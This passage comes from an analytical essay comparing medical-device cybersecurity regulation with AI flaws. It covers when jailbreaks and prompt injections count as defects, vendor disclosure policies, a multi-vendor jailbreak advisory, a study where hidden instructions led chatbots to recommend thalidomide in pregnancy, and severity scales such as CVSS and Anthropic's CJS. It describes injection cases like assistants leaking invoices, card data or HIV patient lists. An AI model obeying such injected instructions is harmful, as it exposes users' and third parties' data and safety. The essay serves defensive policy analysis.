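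*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* takes a more favorable view of the same episode. It cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit and none had a pacing failure, and it describes the updates as cheaper, faster and less harmful than surgery to replace the implants. That comparison is fair but limited, because Abbott itself advised against the surgery and most patients never received the update.

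Abbott sent the patch for the home transmitters over the network, and Qian and colleagues believe it reached nearly 100% of those in active use. This outcome was very different from that of the implants, even though the company, the underlying security problem and many of the patients were the same. The main differences were that the transmitter patch needed no clinic visit and put no implant at immediate risk. AI models that run on the developer's own computers are like the transmitters, while open-weight models are more like the implants.

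### A repair that led to shocks

Even the transmitter patch caused a problem. Qian and colleagues describe a 56-year-old woman whose defibrillator gave her a painful shock while she was sitting on her couch, and a second shock two hours later. Her transmitter had the new software, but her defibrillator still had the old firmware. When the transmitter connected and disconnected several times in a short period, the old firmware treated this as a possible attack and put the defibrillator into backup mode.

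In that mode, the device was set to shock any heart rhythm above 146 beats per minute. She had a history of a less dangerous irregular rhythm that could exceed 150, and her usual settings allowed for it. The doctors concluded that the device had most likely misclassified this rhythm as a deadly one, but they couldn't be certain because a defibrillator in backup mode doesn't record the heartbeat. They restored her settings, installed the new firmware and sent her home.

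A defense against hackers, rather than an attack, hurt her, after the manufacturer had repaired one half of the system and left the other half to a clinic visit that never happened. Among about 83,000 defibrillators of the affected types that used the home transmitter, about 250 (0.30%) went into backup mode in this way, all of them with the old firmware. That rate is about 70 times the rate at which defibrillators needed replacing after an update, which happened to 8 devices. The two aren't directly comparable, because doctors could reset the devices in backup mode and most of these patients may never have received a wrong shock. Still, the figure changes the argument for waiting, because Saxon and colleagues based their view on the absence of attacks, and old firmware turned out to be risky without any attack.

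Abbott wanted doctors to install the update, and one of its employees co-wrote the case report, but the report's central recommendation still seems sound. After the incident, the clinic asked its other patients with old firmware to come in, and 61 received the update without any adverse reaction.

This is relevant to AI systems with several layers of safeguards, because a developer may tighten one layer without realizing that another layer, or a deployer's product, relied on its old behavior. If updates are automatic, any mistake in them reaches everyone.

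### How many warnings, and how fast the repairs

Menon counted 18 FDA safety communications about cybersecurity issued between June 2013 and January 2025. She rates the flaws as high severity in 17 of them and moderate to high in the other, so her ratings do little to separate urgent cases from the rest. Five of the 18 concern components that many manufacturers use, such as the logging software Log4j and a common type of Bluetooth connection.

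The list leaves out the Symbiq notice of July 2015, probably because Menon worked from the notices still on the FDA's website. Her table gives only weak support for the notable increase she sees over time. The FDA issued six of the notices in 2021 and 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in January 2025. The number of notices also depends on when the FDA chooses to issue them, and many repairs never lead to one.

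Recalls are also hard to count. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, an earlier study, searched the FDA's recall database for the words "security" and "privacy". A search like this misses recalls described in other words, as well as routine patches that manufacturers never had to report.

There is even less evidence on how long repairs take. In the cases above, the time from public warning to fix was five months for the Contec monitors, a year for the pacemakers and 20 months for the defibrillators. All three were serious enough to attract the FDA's attention, and the manufacturers may have learned of the flaws before the public did, so they are weak evidence about the typical repair. MedCrypt, a company that sells security products to device makers, found that references to patches in device security advisories fell by 22% in 2024, although section 524B was already in force.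 Its count is a rough guide at best, because an advisory may omit an existing patch or come out before the patch is ready. MedCrypt also found that only 27 of the top 40 manufacturers had a public program for receiving reports of flaws.

Fulfilling a duty to notify may not make anyone safer, because the people who have to act on a warning may not understand it. Organizations representing health care providers and patients told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had difficulty understanding federal communications about vulnerabilities and didn't always know whom to contact.

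### Why the absence of victims proves little

Das and colleagues knew of no cyberattack on a heart implant that had harmed a patient. Menon, writing in 2026 about medical devices of all kinds, reports that the FDA has confirmed no injuries or deaths linked to the flaws described in its notices. The lack of confirmed harm after more than a decade of warnings is good evidence that such attacks are rare. Killing someone through a pacemaker takes skill and proximity, and the attacker usually makes no money from it.

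It is weaker evidence that they have never happened. If an attacker changed the dose on an infusion pump, the nurse would see that the pump had given the wrong dose and would probably report a malfunction. Menon notes that an attack on certain GE Healthcare monitoring systems might go undetected because it could look like normal network traffic. The defibrillator in Qian's case kept no record of the heart rhythm when doctors needed one.

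Most of the harm that people in the field do report comes from disruption to hospitals. Phil Englert of Health-ISAC, an information sharing organization for the health sector, told HealthTech (2026) that ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays, had affected patient safety by interfering with hospital operations. The attackers aren't targeting any particular patient, but care suffers when staff can't use their devices or see the data. A severity rating that covers only the patient attached to the device may not account for this harm.

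We therefore can't tell from this record whether the FDA's rules have saved lives. No harm from hacking had been confirmed before the rules, so there was no baseline from which it could fall, and there is no similar group of devices without rules for comparison. The current law, section 524B, has had especially little time to be tested, since it took effect in 2023, after Hospira, St. Jude and Medtronic had all faced their flaws. The cases do show that manufacturers produced repairs or replacements, often slowly, and that a repair could exist for two years without reaching most of the devices that needed it.

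AI regulators could get better evidence than this if they asked for it. A pacemaker keeps little record of who tried to connect to it, while a developer that runs its own model can keep the text of every exchange for a time. The developer could count attempted and successful attacks before and after a repair. These counts would miss attacks that nobody recognized and everything that happens on downloaded copies of open-weight models, but regulators could use them to test directly whether a duty to fix had reduced the number of successful attacks.

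## When a jailbreak or prompt injection counts as a defect

A regulator that wants to count flaws or order repairs first has to decide what a flaw is. This was fairly easy for infusion pumps and pacemakers. If a stranger can change a pump's dose, the pump is flawed, and the remaining questions are how dangerous the flaw is and what to do about it. With language models, companies and security organizations often disagree about whether there is a flaw at all.

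### Three tests for a defect

Three possible tests help clarify the disagreement when applied to the cases of the man who wants to lock up a hospital's files and the accountant whose assistant emails her invoices to a stranger.

| Test | The hospital jailbreak | The accountant's prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system depart from the behavior its developer describes? | Yes, if the developer says that the model refuses such requests | Yes, since no developer describes an assistant that obeys strangers |
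| Did someone cross a security boundary, and so get data or powers that belong to others? | Probably not, since he only got text in his own session | Yes |
| Does the system pose an unreasonable risk of harm? | Depends on how much the program helps him and how easily others could do the same | Depends on what the assistant may do without asking |

The first test is the easiest to apply, but it relies on the developer's own description. The more things a company said its model would refuse, the more defects it would have, and a company that promised nothing would have none. A law based on this test alone would give companies a reason to promise less.

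The test does help answer one argument against calling jailbreaks defects. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of AI companies' policies on reported flaws, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) point out that nobody expects a spell checker to stop working on abusive text. But AI companies advertise their models' refusals, whereas the makers of spell checkers don't tell the public to expect any.

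The security-boundary test doesn't require anyone to judge whether text is dangerous. It mostly separates prompt injection from jailbreaks, though not perfectly. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes a user who tells a hospital's system to ignore its instructions and list all patients diagnosed with HIV. The user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak, but the records belong to other people.

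A developer that reserves some abilities for approved customers arguably creates a boundary too. Anthropic reserves some abilities for the trusted partners who use Mythos 5. Anyone who jailbroke Fable 5 thoroughly enough would have those abilities as well, which looks a lot like using someone else's account.

The unreasonable-risk test is closest to device practice. The FDA considers the same open port a controlled risk in one device and an uncontrolled risk in another. Likewise, a jailbreak could be a defect in a model that can write working attack software and a curiosity in one that can't. Neither of the other tests takes the hospital's losses into account. The drawback is that someone has to estimate the risk, and reasonable people will arrive at different ratings. (Courts have their own definitions of a defect, which matter once a victim sues.)

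### How security organizations draw the line

Security organizations already handle some prompt injection flaws as ordinary software defects. They give publicly known flaws CVE numbers so that everyone can refer to the same problem. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, which lists CVE records online by type of weakness, includes one for a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. The record lists the affected versions, including those from 16.0 up to 17.6.5, and users can remove the flaw by installing a later version. Microsoft also patched a critical flaw in its Copilot assistant in August, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The flaw let a specially made link run a prompt without the user's consent and extract data from connected applications.

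Jailbreaks fit the CVE system badly. A useful CVE record names a product, the versions with the flaw and, if possible, a version without it. A jailbreak is a way of writing a request, and it may work on several companies' models, any of which may change overnight. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the numbering, describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get a number. The group behind the playbook stressed that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The catalog of weakness types has an entry for flaws in how software builds prompts, but according to an accompanying note reproduced by CIRCL, indirect injection and jailbreaking may have a different root cause. After a large-scale analysis of records from 2021 to 2025 in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) considers it unclear whether the system is ready for AI flaws.

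Google sorts reports by what the attack achieves. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that Google's examples of flaws that qualify for a reward include hidden instructions that unlock a door through Google Home or send the attacker a summary of someone's email. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that attacks on a victim's account or data in a flagship product can earn $20,000, while jailbreaks and prompt injections are out of scope. Given the examples, the exclusion presumably covers only injections that do no more than change the content of an answer.

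Microsoft (2025) similarly counts indirect prompt injection among the security vulnerabilities reported to it, and names the theft of users' data as one of the most widely demonstrated effects. In older guidance, Microsoft described harmful content as an isolated incident with limited harm when only one user sees it. But the same guidance lists "generating ransomware" among the risks of jailbreaks, and a single user could use that ransomware to attack a hospital.

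Piao and colleagues provide the broadest count. They took 264 AI companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each company's policy on reported flaws. Ninety-six companies (36%) had no public channel for reports, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among the policies that took a position, the results were as follows:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
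|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

Companies appear most willing to accept a flaw when their policy describes it as crossing a boundary, but the numbers are small and the policies date from August 2025 or earlier. Most of the 264 companies have no written position on jailbreaks, though they may still fix them. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy, yet Piao and colleagues note that it has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Anthropic has extended its rewards to cover weaknesses in its safeguards.

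### A jailbreak that worked on eight companies' services

In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports affecting many companies, treated jailbreaks much as it would treat a software flaw. It published note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The first jailbreak affected services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral. The second affected all of these except Meta's. Nearly identical wording worked on every service. The center rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but thought such a widespread weakness made an attack more likely.

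DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the only company whose statement appears in the note. The report had apparently included "internal parameters" and a system prompt obtained from the model. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. It considered the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", but promised to keep improving the model's protections.

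The note has entries for six other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the center had received no statement from any of them. According to the note's summary, however, various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. The note also lists DeepSeek as affected by the first jailbreak in one place and not affected in another. It is therefore good evidence that the jailbreaks worked widely, but not of how the companies responded.

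DeepSeek's reply is reasonable under the security-boundary test, because if the model invented the system prompt, nobody obtained anything secret. But it is odd for DeepSeek to deny that the weakness is "architectural". When the same wording works on eight companies' services, the likely cause is something the models share in their design or training, so the weakness may well be architectural, though not specific to DeepSeek.

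Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, comes closer to a test of risk in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It calls a reproducible weakness a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. It counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities and most other safeguard weaknesses as "behavioral flaws".

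Requiring a feasible fix makes some sense for Transluce's purpose of deciding when to warn a developer before publishing, because a warning is less useful if the developer can't act on it. But it would be a bad requirement for a legal duty. Medtronic's old insulin pumps were replaced because no software update could adequately fix them.

### The case against the label

Among companies that exclude AI flaws from their programs, Piao and colleagues found eight that cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven that regarded the behavior as expected, five that said such flaws can't be reliably reproduced, four that accepted the risk as low, and two that said patching was impossible. Google's reasons were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

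A mathematical proof supports the point about infeasibility. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, showed that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). If every language model has this weakness, it may seem unfair to call it a defect in any one of them.

But like the theorem by Pant and colleagues, this proof doesn't show how hard an attack is, which can differ greatly between products. Device law also covers risks that nobody can remove, and the FDA expects manufacturers to keep those risks at an acceptable level. The FDA doesn't excuse a flaw because competitors share it, and several of its safety notices concern components that many manufacturers use. So a weakness shared by the whole technology is a reason not to demand its removal, but a given company may still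 have done too little about it.

A jailbreak shouldn't be ignored just because the answer it produces is available elsewhere. A careful tester will demonstrate a technique on something harmless, and the same technique may also unlock answers that aren't available elsewhere. Others argue that jailbreaks mostly produce information anyone could find elsewhere. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a version from early 2025, exclude harmful answers that are already available online. They also exclude using AI to find flaws in open-source software, on the grounds that people could already do this with public tools. This is a good reason not to worry about any particular answer, but the argument gets weaker as models improve, since the most capable ones can do things no public tool can.

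Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, give a more practical reason why Google doesn't think a bug reward program is the right format for reporting unsafe content. Google wants users to report it through the product's feedback function because this records details, such as the model version, that its safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and carry out long-term safety training across the whole model.

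That may be a sensible way to organize the work, but a company can decline to pay for reports and still have a duty to the public to fix the flaw. Not every fix needs long-term training, either. Anthropic blocked the technique behind the June dispute with a new classifier in under three weeks. Google's own rules distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and require protections against large-scale exploitation. The second requirement is a duty to reduce risk, which is roughly what the FDA expects for a flaw that a manufacturer can't remove.

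A jailbreak can be hard to reproduce because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Testers can repeat the attack and report how often it works, just as Abbott reported how often its pacemaker update failed.

The most persuasive objection is that if every successful jailbreak were a defect requiring a formal response, developers would spend their time on paperwork about trivial cases. Device rules avoid this by letting manufacturers handle controlled risks in routine updates. An AI rule could do the same by defining a defect as an unacceptable risk, rather than counting every prompt that gets through.

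### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

People who agree that prompt injection is a defect may still misunderstand what kind it is. In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that many security professionals assume it works like SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. He considers this assumption dangerous because it leads people to expect a complete fix.

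The protection for databases works because the database engine executes instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, so a job applicant can hide a sentence in his CV telling a recruiter's model to approve him. David C sees filters, labels and special training as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that doesn't have it.

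He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Product builders should therefore assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can use. If the risk that remains after precautions is too high for the product, a language model may be the wrong choice.

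A website that lacks the known protection against SQL injection is defective, and adding the protection fixes it. With prompt injection, the defect lies largely in how much power the builder has given to a component that anyone may be able to manipulate, so an inspector would look at what that component is allowed to do. By that standard, an assistant that reads strangers' email and can make bank transfers without approval is defective on the day of its release, even if nobody has yet found a working attack.

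One possible design rule is based on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. The accountant's assistant has all three. According to Poireault, Meta's version is that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any session that doesn't require human approval. An inspector could check this without attacking the product. But the security researcher Ariel Fogel warned that some attacks work with only two, so a product that follows the rule may still be unsafe.

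The history of SQL injection also shows the risk of waiting. The attack was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. If it took a decade of break-ins for companies to widely adopt the fix for SQL injection, they may be no quicker to take precautions against prompt injection, which they can only contain.

### From a hidden instruction to dangerous medical advice

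*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study in JAMA Network Open, provides the most direct evidence on whether prompt injection could injure patients, and so cause harm in the FDA's sense.

The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for advice. They ran each scenario three times with hidden instructions and three times without on each of three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 108 conversations of each kind. Their software added the hidden instructions to the patient's third message. Some instructions used the patient's details to make a plausible case for a treatment, while others cited invented studies or guidelines. An attack counted as successful if the model's next main recommendation was unsafe.

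The attacks led to unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 (3.7%) without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted two turns later. In all six failed attacks, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

The reported rate for the most dangerous scenarios, 33 of 36 (91.7%), seems to be a mistake. The paper lists five such scenarios, which at nine conversations each makes 45. The counts for the top two levels of harm were probably swapped, in which case the correct figure is 42 of 45 (93.3%) and the conclusion doesn't change.

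In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three larger models. Under attack, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times. None of them recommended it without an attack. Five attempts are very few, since a model that recommended the drug only 55% of the time under attack would still do so in all five attempts about once in 20 such tests. The models are also more than a year old.

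The more serious limitation is how the instructions reached the models. In the test on the larger models, code that imitated malicious software in the patient's browser added the instructions to her message before it was sent, so the model received them as her own words. A criminal with that much control over her browser could instead change the answer on her screen, so even a model that resisted every injection wouldn't protect her.

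Other attacks don't require a compromised browser. Lee and colleagues mention chatbots that retrieve text from health records or the web, and *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* deals with instructions hidden in material such as images. These attacks are closer to the accountant's case, because the attacker only has to get instructions into a file that the model will read.

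The less dramatic scenarios in the medical advice study may be the more realistic ones. No patients took part, and no doctor or pharmacist controlled access to the drugs. A pregnant woman advised to take thalidomide would still need a prescription, but she could buy red ginseng herself. The models recommended it in all 45 of the attacked conversations that the researchers grouped under ginseng, including some with patients who had cancer or bleeding.

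The study shows that injected text can produce dangerous advice, but not how often anyone would follow it. For a medical device, that evidence would probably be enough to require action, since the FDA warned patients about hackable insulin pumps before it knew of anyone being harmed.

### Whether the fault lies in the model, the product or its configuration

In the GitLab and Copilot cases, the companies could fix the faults in their products even if the underlying models remained as easy to mislead as before. A link shouldn't be able to run a prompt without the user's consent, whatever model the product uses.

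Sometimes a vendor doesn't count a prompt injection as a defect because it expects the user's settings to block it. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes how a file's name could carry injected instructions into GitHub's AI programming assistant. According to Tenable, the vendor believed that its Workspace Trust feature should prevent the attack, and so didn't consider it a security issue. That is a fair answer if programmers understand the risk of marking a folder as trusted. If most of them do it just to get on with their work, the vendor is relying on a protection that it has reason to know will fail.

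The company that deploys an agent can also be at fault. In Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers used a simple prompt injection to make a travel-booking agent built with Microsoft's no-code tool leak credit card data and book a trip for $0. A company that deploys an agent like this has given it access to other customers' data and the power to change prices. The system that lists patients with HIV has a similar fault, because it can read records that the person asking has no right to see.

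But Microsoft designed the tool for people who can't program to build agents, and many of those people will know nothing about prompt injection. If the toolmaker had to consider what its users can manage, as the FDA asks of device manufacturers, it would be responsible for safe default settings, and the deployer would be responsible for any powers it adds to the agent.

Most of the fault for a jailbreak usually lies with the developer. A deployer can add a classifier or choose another model, but it can't retrain a model it rents, and the jailbreaks in the CERT note suggest that another model might have had the same weakness. The exception is a company that runs an open-weight model for the public without adding any safeguards, because it chose to omit the only protection it could control.

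The accountant's case involves all three. The model followed a stranger's instructions, the software firm let it send mail without approval, and she may have switched off a warning. The firm still seems the right place to start, because it knew or should have known that no developer could promise a model that ignores every injected instruction, and it could easily have required her approval for emails to new addresses.

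## Scoring how serious a flaw is

Once the software firm knows that the accountant's assistant is defective, it still has to decide whether to fix it tonight or in the next regular update. Some jailbreaks produce a rude limerick, and others might produce working attack software. A duty to fix that exempts trivial cases needs a scale for measuring danger and a threshold above which the company has to act.

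People also have to agree on the scale before they need it. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that the June crisis over Fable 5 showed the harm in having no established process for judging jailbreaks.

### How CVSS builds a score

The obvious candidate is CVSS, which the FDA already suggests to device makers. In version 3.1, the rater answers eight questions about a flaw. Four are about how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, whether it needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether the victim has to do something. Three ask how much the attack damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or services. The last asks whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. Each answer stands for a fixed number, and if the damage doesn't spread, the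 formula is

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

C, I and A stand for the three kinds of damage, each worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56. V, X, P and U stand for the answers about network, conditions, account and victim. The score is the sum of the two lines, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10, but it is 0 if the impact is 0.

In the accountant's case, the attack works over a network (0.85) and needs no special conditions (0.77) or account (0.85). The accountant has to ask for a summary, which counts as an action by the victim (U = 0.62). The stranger gets confidential data (0.56) but doesn't change or disable anything. The impact is about 3.60 and the exploitability about 2.84, so the score is 6.5, or "medium". If the assistant summarized her mail every morning without being asked, U would rise to 0.85 and the score to 7.5, or "high".

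The hospital jailbreak scores 0 because the AI company loses no data and its service keeps running when the man gets his program, so the impact is 0. A rater could call the bypassed safeguard a small loss of integrity, which would raise the score to 4.3. But the limerick would then score 4.3 too, because the formula doesn't account for what the model wrote.

### Where CVSS fits AI badly

A database that is open to SQL injection will normally run the attacker's command every time, but a jailbreak may work only occasionally. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

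1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 attempts, this gives about 51% for the first model and 95% for the second. Real attempts aren't independent. Some requests may never get through, and the developer may close the account after the tenth try, but an attacker can also learn from failed attempts. A severity score should therefore state how many attempts it assumes. CVSS only lets the rater choose between low and high attack complexity.

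CVSS also scores a flaw in a particular product, but the CERT Coordination Center found that one jailbreak may work on many companies' models. In September, a guest interviewed for CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and then used successfully on the most advanced systems. An attacker could develop such a jailbreak on his own computer without any AI company seeing his attempts.

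The most important difference is that the harm from a jailbreak depends on what else the attacker could have used. CVSS doesn't measure this and mostly doesn't need to. Someone who breaks into a hospital's server usually can't get the same patients' records anywhere else, but someone who jailbreaks a model to get attack code may be able to download similar code. Companies' safety policies already take this into account. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), these policies are especially valuable where a model adds risk beyond what similarly effective tools already create. The Forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

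CVSS has had problems with ordinary software too. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that using CVSS severity alone to choose which flaws to fix is no better than choosing at random. The US government used to set federal agencies' repair deadlines by CVSS score, but a recent directive replaced this with a decision procedure that considers factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. This is a useful precedent for AI developers that keep records of how people use their models.

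### The four axes of Anthropic's scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a jailbreak severity scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic scores each one on four axes.

Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if its output is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts' work, and misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker needs their own expertise to tell good answers from bad ones.

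The hospital jailbreak would probably score low here if the program is no better than ransomware that criminals already sell. That seems too lenient if the axis gives little weight to helping beginners. The dismissed employee is a beginner, and there are far more people like him than expert hackers. The draft may partly allow for this, since a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

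Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores 0. Breadth doesn't measure how many companies' models the technique works on, so the scale doesn't solve the problem of jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. It might make the problem worse if raters counted competitors' jailbroken models among the attacker's existing tools. Each company could then claim that its own model added nothing, and a technique that worked on all of them would score 0 for capability gain everywhere. A sensible rule would exclude from the comparison any model that the same technique unlocks.

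Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a technique into a working attack. It is the part of the scale that accounts for probability. According to Resilient Cyber, a jailbreak that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low, and one that works on the first or second try scores high. Time spent finding the technique doesn't count, because this axis assumes that the attacker already has it.

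Discoverability measures how easily attackers can find a technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0. Some cases are hard to score. Hayum reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, but few attackers have the institute's skills.

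Scoring a confidential jailbreak 0 makes sense as a measure of today's risk, but the score can jump when the reporter publishes. A researcher who stays quiet may get a slower repair than one who posts the technique online. If a law tied repair deadlines to the score, it would be safer to rate a confidential jailbreak as though it were about to become public.

### From points to a level

The rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines one of five levels:

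| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or informational |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. According to Mitchell, its examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and a harmless SQL injection exercise like those in common tutorials (CJS-0).

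Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger by the same factor. If each point doubled the danger, a jailbreak with two more points would be four times as dangerous, whichever axes the points came from. Adding points would then be equivalent to multiplying the gain, breadth, ease and discoverability together, just as adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers.

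Without a special rule, a well-known, easy jailbreak would score points for those traits even if it produced only textbook information. Anthropic therefore ends the scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. A zero on any other axis doesn't have this effect. For example, a technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0 for breadth but can still be dangerous if the vulnerability is in widely used software.

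The sum also lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. A jailbreak that gives attackers a little help, but is public, broad and easy, can outscore a secret and narrow one that gives them something devastating. Anthropic partly corrects for this by letting raters use their judgment to raise the calculated level, but never to lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough to need a response on its own, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known flaws, or if nobody can mitigate it soon.

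The last reason makes a flaw more serious if it will stay open for months, whereas Transluce's requirement of a feasible fix would make it less serious. The floor also prevents a company from arguing a bad result down after the calculation, but the company can still be lenient when it gives the points.

### Why the same behavior can fall to zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. It let attackers run their own code on other people's computers, and its CVSS score was 10, according to the security company Rapid7. The Apache Software Foundation released a fix on December 10, 2021.

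Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, and assumes that no other tool or model could find it then. The jailbreak would have given attackers a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew to protect, so its level is high or at least well above zero. If the same thing happened today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, and the scoring would stop at CJS-0. The score drops because the attacker's other tools have improved, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

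Log4Shell is still dangerous, and its CVSS score hasn't changed. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists it among the most commonly exploited flaws, and that it may take years to find and fix every copy. The two scores can differ because CVSS rates the flaw in Log4j, while CJS rates what the jailbroken model adds. A hospital with an old copy of Log4j should install the update urgently. Retraining the model would not protect the hospital, since attackers can find the old copy with an ordinary scanner.

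Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do is a fair way to decide what an AI company owes the public, but a poor way to track the total danger. As models improve, more attacks will be possible with tools that anyone can get. Each new jailbreak will add less and may score lower, even if successful attacks become more common. A regulator that looked only at CJS levels might conclude that the danger was falling. Each score also needs a date and a list of the tools the rater used for comparison, so that others can check it later.

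### A prompt injection that scores nothing

Suppose 2,000 small firms use the accountant's email assistant. A stranger sends all of them a message with a hidden instruction to forward recent invoices, and it works on one firm in five. He uses the invoices to send convincing payment requests to the firms' clients, at an average cost of $5,000 per affected firm. The total loss is

2,000 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $2 million

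The first question on the CJS scale is how much offensive skill the model gave the stranger. The model forwarded some emails, which anyone can do. It found no vulnerability and wrote no malicious code, so the capability gain is arguably zero. Scoring therefore stops at the first question, and a $2 million theft is rated informational.

A more generous rater might say that the injection gave the stranger something his existing tools didn't, since he couldn't read these mailboxes before. The flaw would then score points for letting him reach many targets with one easy message. But no axis measures what the victims lost or whether they can get it back, so the score would be much the same if the mailboxes contained nothing sensitive.

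Anthropic designed the scale for a different problem, so this isn't a fault in it, but it would be a mistake to write a law on AI flaws around it. CVSS does better because it at least counts the loss of confidential data, although it would give the same score of 6.5 whether the flaw affected one firm or 2,000.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) gives a standard list of what a risk assessment should contain: the hazard, how often it is likely to occur, and its consequences. CJS covers the hazard well, and its ease and discoverability factors give some indication of likely frequency. It addresses consequences mainly under capability gain, which covers what an attacker could do with the output but not what happens to the model's own user.

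For prompt injection, the consequences depend mostly on the product. Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak scale should eventually account for what data and systems the model can reach and what it can do without approval. Only the deployer knows this, so the deployer would have to do part of the scoring. Resilient Cyber expects that most organizations won't, because most never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances.

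The AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, may fill this gap. It covers AI flaws in general, starting with those of agents. Resilient Cyber's article recommends it as the natural place for a common standard, but the article's writer is one of the project's founding members. The system was still at version 0.8 when the article came out.

### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

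Several organizations have proposed other scales for jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum published one in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, has its own *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework*. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, grades whole AI systems. Hayum proposes a scale for the US government.

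| Proposal | What it rates | What counts |
|---|---|---|
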